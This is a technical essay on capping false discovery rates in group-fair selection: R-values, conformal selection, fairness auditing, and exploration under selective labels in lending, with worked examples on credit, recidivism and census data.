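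In the proof, a cut-off starts below everyone's score and rises. Each time it passes someone with Y = 0, that person is equally likely to be any of the remaining people with Y = 0, in the calibration set or among the new cases. Suppose three of each remain. The number of new ones divided by one more than the number of calibration ones is 3/4. After the cut-off passes the next person with Y = 0, the ratio is either 3/3 or 2/4, with equal probability, so its average is still 3/4. Because the ratio has no tendency to rise or fall, the mistakes in the calibration set are a fair guide to the unseen mistakes among the new cases, wherever the method stops the cut-off.

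In the simulations, γ stayed within about 0.01 of 1. A conservative version of the R-value removes γ by multiplying each value by (n + 1) and dividing by one more than the number of calibration cases with Y = 0. If 25 of 99 calibration cases have Y = 0, an R-value of 0.20 becomes 0.77. This version would leave many people undecided, so Rava and colleagues mainly use the original.

For batches with very few new cases, one version of the R-value uses calibration cases as well as new ones to estimate the share of the group with high scores. This makes the R-value much more stable with only five new cases. The guarantee for this version adds one to the number of people selected, so if the only selection is a mistake, the error rate counts as 50% instead of 100%.

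### Conformal selection

Conformal selection, a method from hypothesis testing, leads to the same rule. Jin and Candès introduced it in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022). It gives each candidate a p-value of (F + 1)/(n + 1), which is small when few calibration cases with Y = 0 score as high as the candidate. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then finds the largest K for which the Kth smallest p-value is at most αK/m, and selects the K candidates with the smallest p-values.

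In the example above, the p-value is 0.04 and K/m is 0.20, so the condition 0.04 ≤ 0.20α holds when α is at least 20%. Running conformal selection separately in each group is therefore equivalent to using R-values.

The equivalence is useful because Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, proves that this rule's expected false discovery rate is at most α itself if past and new cases are independent draws from the same population. Applying this result within each group makes the factor γ unnecessary.

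Jin and Candès tested their method on recruitment data, with limits of 10%, 20% and 50% on the expected share of unqualified people on a shortlist. They counted candidates as qualified only if they had received a job offer, so if recruiters had been reluctant to hire women, some qualified women would count as false discoveries. The limit applied to the whole shortlist, not to each group separately.

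Later work has mostly kept the overall limit. Nair, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying conformal selections*, look for the most varied set of candidates that satisfies it, and test the method on hiring data. *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) adapts conformal selection to hierarchical data, and *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) lets users choose the limit after seeing the data. None of these methods caps the rate in each group, so a varied shortlist could include many women, most of them selected wrongly.

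*A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) does compare groups, but its method produces a set of possible outcomes for each person instead of selecting people. It mainly limits differences between groups in how often these sets contain a given outcome. An extension covers predictive parity and, unlike the R-value, doesn't require anyone's group at the moment of decision. However, it guarantees a solution only when the permitted gap exceeds the difference between the groups' outcome distributions. With base rates of one-half and one-third, the permitted gap must exceed 16.7 percentage points.

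### When the average hides the risk

The added one in the R-value's numerator matters in small groups. Even if no calibration case with Y = 0 scores as high as a new applicant, the estimate is 1/(n + 1) divided by the share of new applicants who score at least that high. The method therefore selects either nobody or at least a share 1/(α(n + 1)) of the group's new applicants. Choi describes the same effect for a related rule that calibrates only on people with Y = 0. With 199 such people, 2,000 new candidates and a 10% cap, that rule selects either nobody or at least 100 candidates.

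Suppose the bank has 200 calibration cases from group B, many new applicants and a 10% cap. It must lend either to nobody in B or to at least 5% of applicants, but lending to the top 5% already gives a false discovery rate of 15%. For about three-quarters of the calibration samples the bank might draw, it lends to nobody in B. The false discovery rate averaged over all samples is below 10%, so the guarantee holds even though the bank exceeds the cap whenever it lends in B.

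More data reduces this problem, but the false discovery rate still varies from batch to batch. In one of Rava and colleagues' simulations with a 10% cap, the 90% range for men was about 5% to 15%.

Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, bound the actual share of mistakes in a batch. When past and new cases are exchangeable, the ranks of the new scores among the old ones follow a known distribution, whatever the data. Simulating that distribution gives an upper bound that holds at every cut-off at once with, say, 90% probability, so a bank could choose its cut-off after looking at the bounds.

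The method covers one population at a time. A bank with five groups could calculate a 98% bound for each and be at least 90% confident that all five hold, but the bounds for small groups would be loose.

### When new cases differ from old ones

Exchangeability fails if the economy changes between the past loans and the new ones. Choi calculates how far the false discovery rate can rise when the share of people with Y = 0 changes from p to r but their scores keep the same distribution. With large samples, the worst case is r × min(1, α/p). If the share rises from 20% to 80%, a 10% cap can allow a false discovery rate approaching 40%. If a recession raises the default rate among applicants from 10% to 20%, a 5% cap can allow a false discovery rate of 10%.

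When a recession hits one group harder, the cap may fail for that group while still holding for everyone else. Calibrating only on past cases with Y = 0 avoids the problem, provided new cases with Y = 0 have the same distribution of scores.

Changes in the scores can do more damage. Choi gives an example with 999 calibration cases, all with Y = 0, and 2,000 new candidates, 80% of whom have Y = 0 on average. If 1.5% of the new people with Y = 0 score higher than anyone in the calibration set, the false discovery rate is at least 82% despite a 10% cap. The example is extreme because the score ranks everyone with Y = 1 last, but a lender has reason to worry if a few fraudsters learn to produce applications that get top scores.

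A safer approach is to calibrate on a random sample of the new population with known outcomes. With a 10% cap, the sample must contain at least nine people before the method can select anyone, and in practice it needs many more. Applying the method by group requires a separate sample for each group. A lender can get such a sample only by approving some applicants at random.

### Leaving people undecided

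The R-value method can also cap mistakes among negative decisions. A bank might require that at most 10% of the people it approves default and at most 10% of those it refuses would have repaid. It would postpone a decision on everyone else and ask them for more information. Rava and colleagues treat each indecision as a wasted opportunity, not an error, and aim to keep indecisions to a minimum.

With perfectly calibrated scores, the two 10% caps give these results in the lending example:

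| | Approved | Undecided | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Group B | 2.3% | 60.5% | 37.3% |

The share of cases left undecided is almost the same in both groups, but approvals make up half the decisions in A and only about one in 18 in B. This difference would not show up in a count of undecided cases alone.

The harm from an indecision depends on what happens next. A loan applicant may only have to send more documents, while a defendant may have to await review in jail. The caps also don't cover the reviewers' decisions. If a loan officer with no new information approved the more promising half of the undecided applicants in A, 25% of all the bank's borrowers in A would default.

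### Results on simulated and real data

Rava and colleagues compared their method with a version that uses the same scores but calculates R-values for everyone together. They simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 2,500 past cases and 1,000 new ones, split evenly between men and women on average. Half the men defaulted, and the default rate among women varied from 15% to 85%. The cap was 10% each for predictions of default and repayment.

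Calculating R-values without regard to gender kept the overall rate within the cap, but the rates for men and women diverged as their default rates did. Removing gender from the score as well widened the gap. Calculating R-values within each gender kept both rates close to 10%, though they rose slightly above it at the extremes. This method also left slightly more people undecided.

The choice of model affected the number of indecisions more than the error rates. All four kinds of model met the cap for predictions of default. In the most extreme case, three of them made no decision for nearly 20% of people, and XGBoost, a popular machine-learning method, made none for closer to 30%.

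On ProPublica's data, the researchers predicted which of 6,172 defendants would reoffend, using caps from 15% to 30% and 1,000 random splits. When the method ignored race, the false discovery rate was below the cap for Black defendants and above it for everyone else. Calculating R-values separately by race brought both rates to the cap and left almost the same share of people undecided.

This did not benefit Black defendants, whose false discovery rate was already below the cap. The method could raise that rate only by flagging Black defendants with lower scores, which a cap alone does not require.

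The other dataset came from the 1994 US census and covered 10,771 women and 21,790 men. The task was to identify people who earned more than $50,000, with caps ranging from 5% to 30%. The version that ignored sex met the cap for men but not for women. Calculating R-values separately for each sex met it for both, but left slightly more people undecided at some caps.

### Does minimising indecision equalise the groups?

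Rava and colleagues argue that their method equalises false discovery rates across groups as well as capping them. A rule that leaves as few people undecided as possible has to make as many mistakes as the cap allows in every group, so every group's rate should equal α.

This holds only if the cap binds in every group. Suppose an agency uses the census data to select people who earn $50,000 or less for assistance, with a 20% cap. About 11% of the women earn more than that, so the agency can select every woman and have a false discovery rate of about 11%. About 31% of the men earn more, so it has to stop selecting men when their rate reaches 20%. Both groups meet the cap and no woman is undecided, but the false discovery rate is about 11% for women and 20% for men.

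The published experiments don't test such a case. On ProPublica's data, flagging everyone would be wrong for 44% of Black defendants and 59% of other defendants, well above the highest cap tested, 30%. In the census task, labeling everyone a high earner would be wrong for 89% of women and 69% of men. The cap in the simulations was also always low enough to bind.

Rates also differ when the cap rules out selecting anyone in one group, because the method then counts that group's rate as zero.

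Even when the cap binds, equality comes from the goal of minimising indecision, which a decision-maker may have good reasons to reject. With the earlier payoffs of 200 and −500, a bank would stop lending in group A at a score of 0.714. Minimising indecision under a 20% cap would lower that cutoff to 0.6, and the extra loans would lose an average of about 40 each. A benefits agency that minimised indecision under a 50% cap on mistaken inquiries would investigate everyone in a group with scores like A's, even though half of them are honest.

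### Auditing a cap after the outcomes are known

An auditor who knows the outcomes can test whether a classifier has exceeded its cap, but the result depends on whether the test requires proof of a violation or proof of compliance. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) certify a classifier as fair whenever their test finds no statistically significant disparity. Applied to a 10% cap, such a rule would certify a classifier that made 4 mistakes among 20 selections from a group, but not one that made 40 among 200, although the measured rate is 20% in both cases. A classifier could therefore be certified because it selected too few people for the test to detect a problem.

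*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) certifies a violation only when the lower confidence limit of a disparity exceeds a preset tolerance. With large samples and a 5% significance level, this rule falsely reports a violation about 5% of the time when the true disparity equals the tolerance, and almost never when it is below. Its early warnings allow more false alarms near the tolerance in order to miss fewer violations.

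The stricter test suits a regulator who may impose a fine, and the looser one suits a bank checking its own decisions. Neither test establishes that a classifier has met its cap. To establish that, the auditor needs an upper confidence limit on the false discovery rate that is below the cap. For example, 10 mistakes among 200 selections would meet this standard under a 10% cap.

An auditor who tests 100 groups that are all exactly at the cap, each at the 5% level, will wrongly flag about five of them by chance. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), Cherian and Candès estimate the sampling error by repeatedly resampling the data, then use Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure to decide which groups to flag. This limits the expected share of flagged groups that are actually within the tolerance. The limit holds in large samples if the groups don't overlap or the outcome is binary.

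*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) counts only the part of a disparity that sampling error cannot plausibly explain. Under a 10% cap, 40 mistakes among 200 selections would count as an excess of about five percentage points, because the lower limit on the false discovery rate is 15%. Four mistakes among 20 would count as no excess. This avoids penalising a classifier for bad luck, but it gives no weight to a real excess in a group with few selections. An auditor could get a clearer answer by pooling several years of decisions, if neither the classifier nor the applicants had changed much over that time.

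## Keeping the cap when outcomes are seen only for those selected

A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it lends to her. It can measure the false discovery rate of its current rule, but it learns nothing new about the kinds of people it refuses. Researchers call this partial feedback, selective labels or censored feedback. A strict cap can make the problem worse, because a bank that may lend only where it is fairly confident of repayment will keep refusing the groups it knows least about. The bank would learn more by lending to more of them, but it would usually see more defaults.

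Learning theorists call the problem apple tasting, because you can only find out whether an apple is good by biting it. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), a learner picks a case from a pool, predicts its label, and gets no feedback after predicting 0. A problem counts as learnable if the number of mistakes grows more slowly than the number of cases. A learner can meet that standard despite many bad early selections, which a cap applied in every round would forbid.

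### How a group stays shut out

Suppose 85% of the best applicants in a group would repay, but the bank has only 20 old loans to judge them by. There is about a 17% chance that five or more of those loans defaulted. If so, the bank would estimate a default rate of 25% or more, and a 20% cap on the group would stop it lending to any of these applicants. It would get no new records, so its estimate would never improve. With 200 old loans, the chance of a measured rate above 20% would be only about 2%.

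The bank corrects errors in the other direction, so they don't last as long as errors that keep people out. If it wrongly believes that only 5% of these applicants default, it lends to them, sees the true rate and adjusts.

Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing*, describe a related problem for a lender that relies on a single score. The lender sees defaults only among applicants who scored above its cut-off, so it concludes that defaulters typically have high scores. It then raises the cut-off, and the next defaulters it sees have even higher scores. The cut-off can end up too high, with too few loans going to minority groups.

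Partial feedback also hides some disparities. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that the true positive rate among accepted applicants is always 100%, because the bank accepted all of them. The measured gap in this rate between groups is therefore zero, even if the bank refuses many good applicants from one group.

Observed outcomes are enough to calculate the false discovery rate of the current rule, but not of a rule that selects more people. Suppose a bank has made 800 loans, 80 of which defaulted, and considers lending to 100 of the people it refused. Its false discovery rate would fall from 10% to 8.9% if all 100 repaid, and rise to 20% if none did.

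Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, use this kind of worst-case reasoning to judge whether a lender could improve its rule without exploring. Sometimes they can construct a rule that is more accurate for both groups, with no larger gap in selection rates, whatever the refused applicants would have done. These results don't cover the false discovery rate. For other measures, they assume that accepted and refused applicants with the same file are equally likely to repay, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance, which is false if a bank has shut out a whole group.

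### A budget for exploration

The worst case also suggests a safe way to explore. The bank in the last example could lend to 100 people it knows nothing about and still be sure of meeting a 20% cap. Keswani and colleagues build their algorithm on this idea. They sort applicants into types, each a combination of features and group, and divide the types into two regions. The exploit region contains the types that the bank has already explored enough, and the explore region contains the rest. Each round then works as follows:

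1. Train a classifier on the exploit region to maximise profit or another measure of utility. Its false discovery rate must be at most α_exploit, a limit stricter than the cap α, and it must select at least a share λ.
2. Select everyone in the exploit region whom the classifier approves. Call their number n_exploit.
3. Select a limited number of people at random from the explore region.
4. Observe the outcomes of everyone selected, and move a type to the exploit region once its total exploration weight passes a threshold τ.

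The gap between α_exploit and α pays for the third step. If every explored person defaults, the bank has α_exploit × n_exploit + n_explore bad loans out of n_exploit + n_explore. Setting this share equal to α gives the exploration budget:

n_explore = n_exploit × (α − α_exploit) / (1 − α).

With α at 15%, α_exploit at 10% and 850 selections in the exploit region, the bank may explore 850 × 0.05 / 0.85, or 50 people. It expects 85 defaults among the 850. Even if all 50 explored borrowers default, the expected total is 135 bad loans out of 900, exactly 15%.

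The budget of 50 explored borrowers is cautious. If half of them repay, the false discovery rate is only 12.2%. A bank that could rely on half repaying could explore 121 borrowers and still meet the cap.

The biggest loss from exploring may be the safe loans that the bank gives up to make room for it. In group A from the earlier lending example, scores are evenly spread, and a 15% cap allows loans to 300 of every 1,000 applicants. With α_exploit at 10%, the bank lends to 200 and explores 12 others. The 100 people it no longer lends to score between 0.7 and 0.8, so about 75 of them would have repaid.

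The training step has to correct for the bank's past choices. Suppose two types of applicant are equally common, but the bank accepted 900 of the first type, of whom 5% defaulted, and 100 of the second, of whom 30% defaulted. The default rate among its borrowers is 7.5%. The bank also keeps the applications it refused, so it knows the two types are equally common and can weight them equally. This gives 17.5%, the default rate it would face if it lent to both types alike. The correction fails if past decisions depended on something that predicts repayment but isn't in the file, such as a good impression at an interview.

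The published steps start with an empty exploit region, so a bank that followed them exactly would make no loans in the first round and therefore have no exploration budget. In practice, the bank has to start with the types its old rule already accepted.

### Whom to explore

The bank can choose how to weight people in the explore region, as long as everyone there has some chance of selection. If it has no information about them, it can draw them with equal probability. If its classifier is partly reliable there, it can favour people the classifier approves. One formula gives each person a weight of β + (1 − β)f, where f is 1 if the classifier approves them and 0 if it refuses them. With β at 0.2, approved people are five times as likely to get an exploratory loan as refused people.

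A "fair" version multiplies this weight by the group's share of the explore region. Keswani and colleagues intend this to speed up exploration of groups the bank knows little about, but it can slow it down. Suppose the explore region contains 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, all with the same prediction. Uniform sampling would draw 10% of the explored people from B. The extra factor gives each member of A nine times the weight of a member of B, so only 1.2% would come from B. They also suggest dividing by the group's share of all applicants, which does favour small groups.

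### What the theorems promise

Keswani and colleagues prove three results. For all three, they assume that the bank's starting rule is (α, λ)-feasible, meaning it already meets the cap and the floor. They also assume that each round brings a large enough number n of new applicants, drawn independently from a population that doesn't change, and that these applicants' outcomes are known before the next round.

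- **The cap holds.** In any given round, the bank's selections meet the cap with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ can be as small as the bank likes if n is large enough.
- **No group loses ground.** If each group has its own classifier, then the new classifier's utility for each group in the exploit region is at least that of any earlier one, minus a small error ε.
- **The classifier approaches the best one.** After at least 1/σ rounds, utility in each group is within ε of what the best classifier under the cap would achieve with full information. Here σ is the smallest share of the exploration weight that any type in the group receives. The starting rule must also beat the cap by a margin of ε.

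The guarantee in the third result can take a very long time to apply. If the bank explores 100 types equally, σ is 1/100 and the theorem requires 100 rounds. If the bank has to wait two years to see whether a loan is repaid, 100 rounds take 200 years. The bank may do well much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The proof of the second result has a gap. It treats each group's classifier as the solution to a separate problem, with its own cap and floor, so lending to one group can't reduce lending to the other. But the algorithm imposes only one cap on the whole population. If exploration reveals many applicants in group A who are profitable but fairly risky, lending to them uses up room under the shared cap. The bank may then have to raise its cut-off for everyone, which would reduce lending to group B.

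### Why a low floor needs more data

The proofs use an explicit bound on the number of applicants per round:

n ≥ 12|D| / (τ × ε³ × α_explore × λ) × log(|D| / (δσ)),

where |D| is the number of types and α_explore is the margin reserved for exploration. The floor λ is in the denominator because the exploration budget is proportional to the number of ordinary selections. A bank that makes half as many loans can explore half as many people, so it needs twice as many applicants to learn the same amount about each type.

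A low floor also makes the false discovery rate harder to estimate. The rate is a ratio whose denominator may be as small as λ, so an error of ε in the estimated shares can become an error of up to about 10ε/λ in the rate. If the floor halves, the bank must halve ε to keep that error fixed. Since the bound contains ε³, the required number of applicants rises by a factor of 16.

The formula requires far more applicants than any real bank has. With 100 types explored equally, a 10% floor, a margin of five percentage points, τ = 0.5, ε = 0.03 and 95% confidence, it requires more than 200 billion per round. A much smaller number may be enough in practice, because the bound is a sufficient condition and doesn't rely on any similarity between types. Keswani and colleagues note that if similar applicants have similar outcomes, |D| can be the number of clusters instead of the number of types.

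### Results on income and credit data

The larger experiment used the Californian income data mentioned earlier, a version of Adult with about 251,000 people, with race as the group. Keswani and colleagues split the data into 40 parts and used one as the starting records and the rest as successive rounds of applicants. They skewed the starting records heavily towards people with Y = 1, to imitate a lender that had accepted only safe cases. The cap was 15%, and the payoffs were 200 and −500, as in the earlier examples. They repeated the experiment 50 times with different random splits.

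For German Credit, with sex as the group, each round drew 500 people with replacement from only 1,000 records, so the same borrowers came up repeatedly.

The comparison included a classifier trained on an unbiased sample, which a real lender wouldn't have, and a classifier with the same cap and a limit on the selection gap but no exploration. It also included three earlier methods without a cap, by Kilbertus and colleagues (2020), Yang and colleagues (2022) and Rateike and colleagues (2022). Each cell gives the Adult result, then the German Credit result, with gaps in percentage points.

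| Method | Revenue per round (thousands) | FDR | Selection gap | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring, no fairness constraint | 71.5, 6.4 | 15%, 11% | 2, 7 | 8, 8 |
| Exploring, with both fairness measures | 74.1, 8.8 | 15%, 11% | 1, 5 | 6, 6 |
| Unbiased sample | 75.7, 9.7 | 14%, 15% | 3, 15 | 12, 15 |
| Cap and selection limit, no exploring | 71.1, 8.7 | 14%, 13% | 3, 5 | 11, 6 |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | 44.9, 9.7 | 12%, 24% | 3, 11 | 9, 9 |
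| Yang and colleagues (2022) | −14.7, −1.7 | 35%, 29% | 12, 8 | 12, 6 |
| Rateike and colleagues | −17.2, 2.2 | 12%, 25% | 2, 4 | 2, 5 |

The two fairness measures are a limit on the gap in selection rates when training the classifier and the group weighting when exploring. Neither limits the false discovery rate within a group, and the cap applies only to the selected pool as a whole.

On Adult, exploration raised revenue by only about 4% over the capped classifier that didn't explore, and cut the gap in true positive rates from 11 percentage points to 6. The reported spread in revenue is around 12,000, four times the revenue gain. On German Credit, the two methods performed almost equally well.

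When the groups on Adult were men and women, the classifier that didn't explore had smaller gaps than the exploring method with both fairness measures. Its gaps were two points in selection rates and three in true positive rates, compared with seven and eight for the exploring method. Exploration earned about 8% more revenue. So the evidence that exploration reduces disparities depends on which groups one compares.

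On Adult, the method of Rateike and colleagues lost money even though its false discovery rate averaged 12%, a rate at which the average selection would earn 116. Keswani and colleagues explain that the method made very many bad selections in the early rounds. The 12% is an average over rounds, so those rounds count no more than later ones with few mistakes.

The tables omit selection rates, but one can estimate them for German Credit because each selection earns 200 − 700 × FDR on average. If every round resembled the average, the exploring method with both fairness measures selected about 14% of applicants, and the method of Kilbertus and colleagues selected about 60%. The latter had a false discovery rate of 24% and earned slightly more. On these data, a lender that cared only about revenue would have had no reason to adopt the cap, and many more people would have got loans without it.

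Keswani and colleagues reduced exploration over time by setting α_exploit to 0.075 × t^0.2 in round t. For every 1,000 ordinary selections, this allows 88 exploratory ones in round 1, 37 in round 10, 16 in round 20 and none from round 32 onwards. Since λ was zero, the bound on n is infinite, so the theorems give no guarantee for these experiments.

### Exploring under a cap for each group

A separate cap for each group makes exploration much harder. Under a population cap, 850 ordinary loans in group A can offset 50 exploratory loans in group B, even if all 50 default.

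With a cap on each group, the number of exploratory loans the bank may make in B depends on how many ordinary loans it makes there. If it makes 85 ordinary loans, it may make five exploratory ones. If it makes none, it may not explore at all, so a group that gets no loans will continue to get none. A rule meant to protect a group's members from bad selections can therefore prevent the bank from ever finding out that they are good risks.

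A regulator could avoid this by exempting a limited number of exploratory loans from the group cap and requiring the bank to report them separately. If the bank makes 50 such loans to B in a year and seven default, the 95% interval for the default rate runs from 7% to 26%, which is too wide to show whether a 20% cap is met. After five years at the same rate, with 35 defaults among 250 loans, the interval runs from 10% to 19%, and the bank would have good evidence that it could lend to these applicants under the cap.

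### Cheaper ways to learn

Yang and colleagues limit how far below the cut-off the bank explores. In their simulations, exploring further below the cut-off produced more false positives at first, but the bank corrected its estimates faster and later refused fewer good applicants. Their method had more trouble with small groups. In the Adult dataset, only 1,080 non-white people had high incomes, and the estimate for them was still wrong at the end. Their analysis also assumes that the scores follow a distribution of a known shape, and Keswani and colleagues give this assumption as a reason to avoid the approach.

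The bank can also explore with smaller loans. Yang and colleagues show that this can lower the total cost but slows learning, because some people who would default on a large loan repay a small one. Suppose 40% of applicants would default on a full loan, and half of those would repay a small one. The bank would see a 20% default rate on small loans, but full loans to the same people would default at 40% and exceed a 20% cap.

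Lenders can use credit reports to estimate whether rejected applicants would have defaulted, without making exploratory loans. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) does this by following rejected applicants over time and using their record on other credit products. This method is less useful for people whom every lender has refused, who are also the people a strict cap is most likely to affect.

Another option is to predict the missing outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues found that this improves credit scorecards only modestly, and Valdrighi and colleagues show that it can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a model underestimates the repayment rate of refused applicants by 20 percentage points in both groups, and the bank refuses 40% of A and 90% of B. The estimated repayment rate for all applicants is then eight points too low in A and 18 points too low in B, so ten points of the apparent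 gap come from the model's errors.

Valdrighi and colleagues therefore train a lending policy that accepts some riskier applicants to make its predictions for the rest more reliable. They tested it in a simulation in which repaying raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. Three existing methods that measured fairness only among accepted applicants left gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points in true positive rates. The new policy, which doesn't limit the false discovery rate, reduced the gap to three points but earned about 60% less profit than a policy trained only to make money.

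### Lending to one person to learn about others

Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that an exploratory loan to someone who can't repay may damage her finances and severely affect her credit score. Favouring applicants whom the classifier rates well reduces this risk, but random exploration can still pick someone who will default, and they call for strategies that put less risk on individuals.

The budget allows for the worst case only as a precaution, so no explored borrower has to default. But the third theorem requires every type of applicant to have some chance of selection, including those the bank has good reason to expect will default. A bank could exclude them, as Yang and colleagues do by exploring only above a minimum score. It would then lose the guarantee of eventually finding the best classifier, but little else if it was right about those applicants.

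Medical trials raise the same problem. A doctor has a duty to give each patient the best available treatment, but a trial may give some patients a worse one so that others benefit. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) warns that some subgroups may bear more of this burden than others, and that refusing to explore can also be unfair because it leaves doctors ignorant. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, prove that policies that minimise the total burden of exploring place it on the most disadvantaged groups whenever possible. Baek and Farias propose dividing the burden between groups by a rule from bargaining theory.

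In lending, however, the group that bears the risk may also gain the most. Members of a group with thin records take most of the exploratory loans, and later members of that group benefit if the loans go well. This helps justify the policy to the group, but not to a borrower who defaults. A bank could do more for her by offering a smaller loan, telling her that it is uncertain about her application, or absorbing the loss without reporting it to credit bureaus.

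Exploration may also give applicants with similar files different answers. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* that this could breach European non-discrimination law in some cases. They still argue that members of a minority shouldn't be disadvantaged by a model's uncertainty, particularly when past exclusion caused it. They suggest exploring more where the model is less certain, which may help a minority group without favouring people because they belong to it.

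Some lenders may not need to explore deliberately. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) cites work giving conditions under which certain simple models learn well while always making the choice that looks best. Under those conditions, no applicant has to receive a worse decision for the sake of later applicants.

The case for exploration is much weaker when selection burdens the person selected. An applicant who gets an exploratory loan at least asked for a loan. If a benefits agency used the same budget, 50 of its 900 inquiries would go to people it had chosen because it knew little about them. The cap would allow this even if all 50 were honest, and those claimants would gain nothing from the inquiry.
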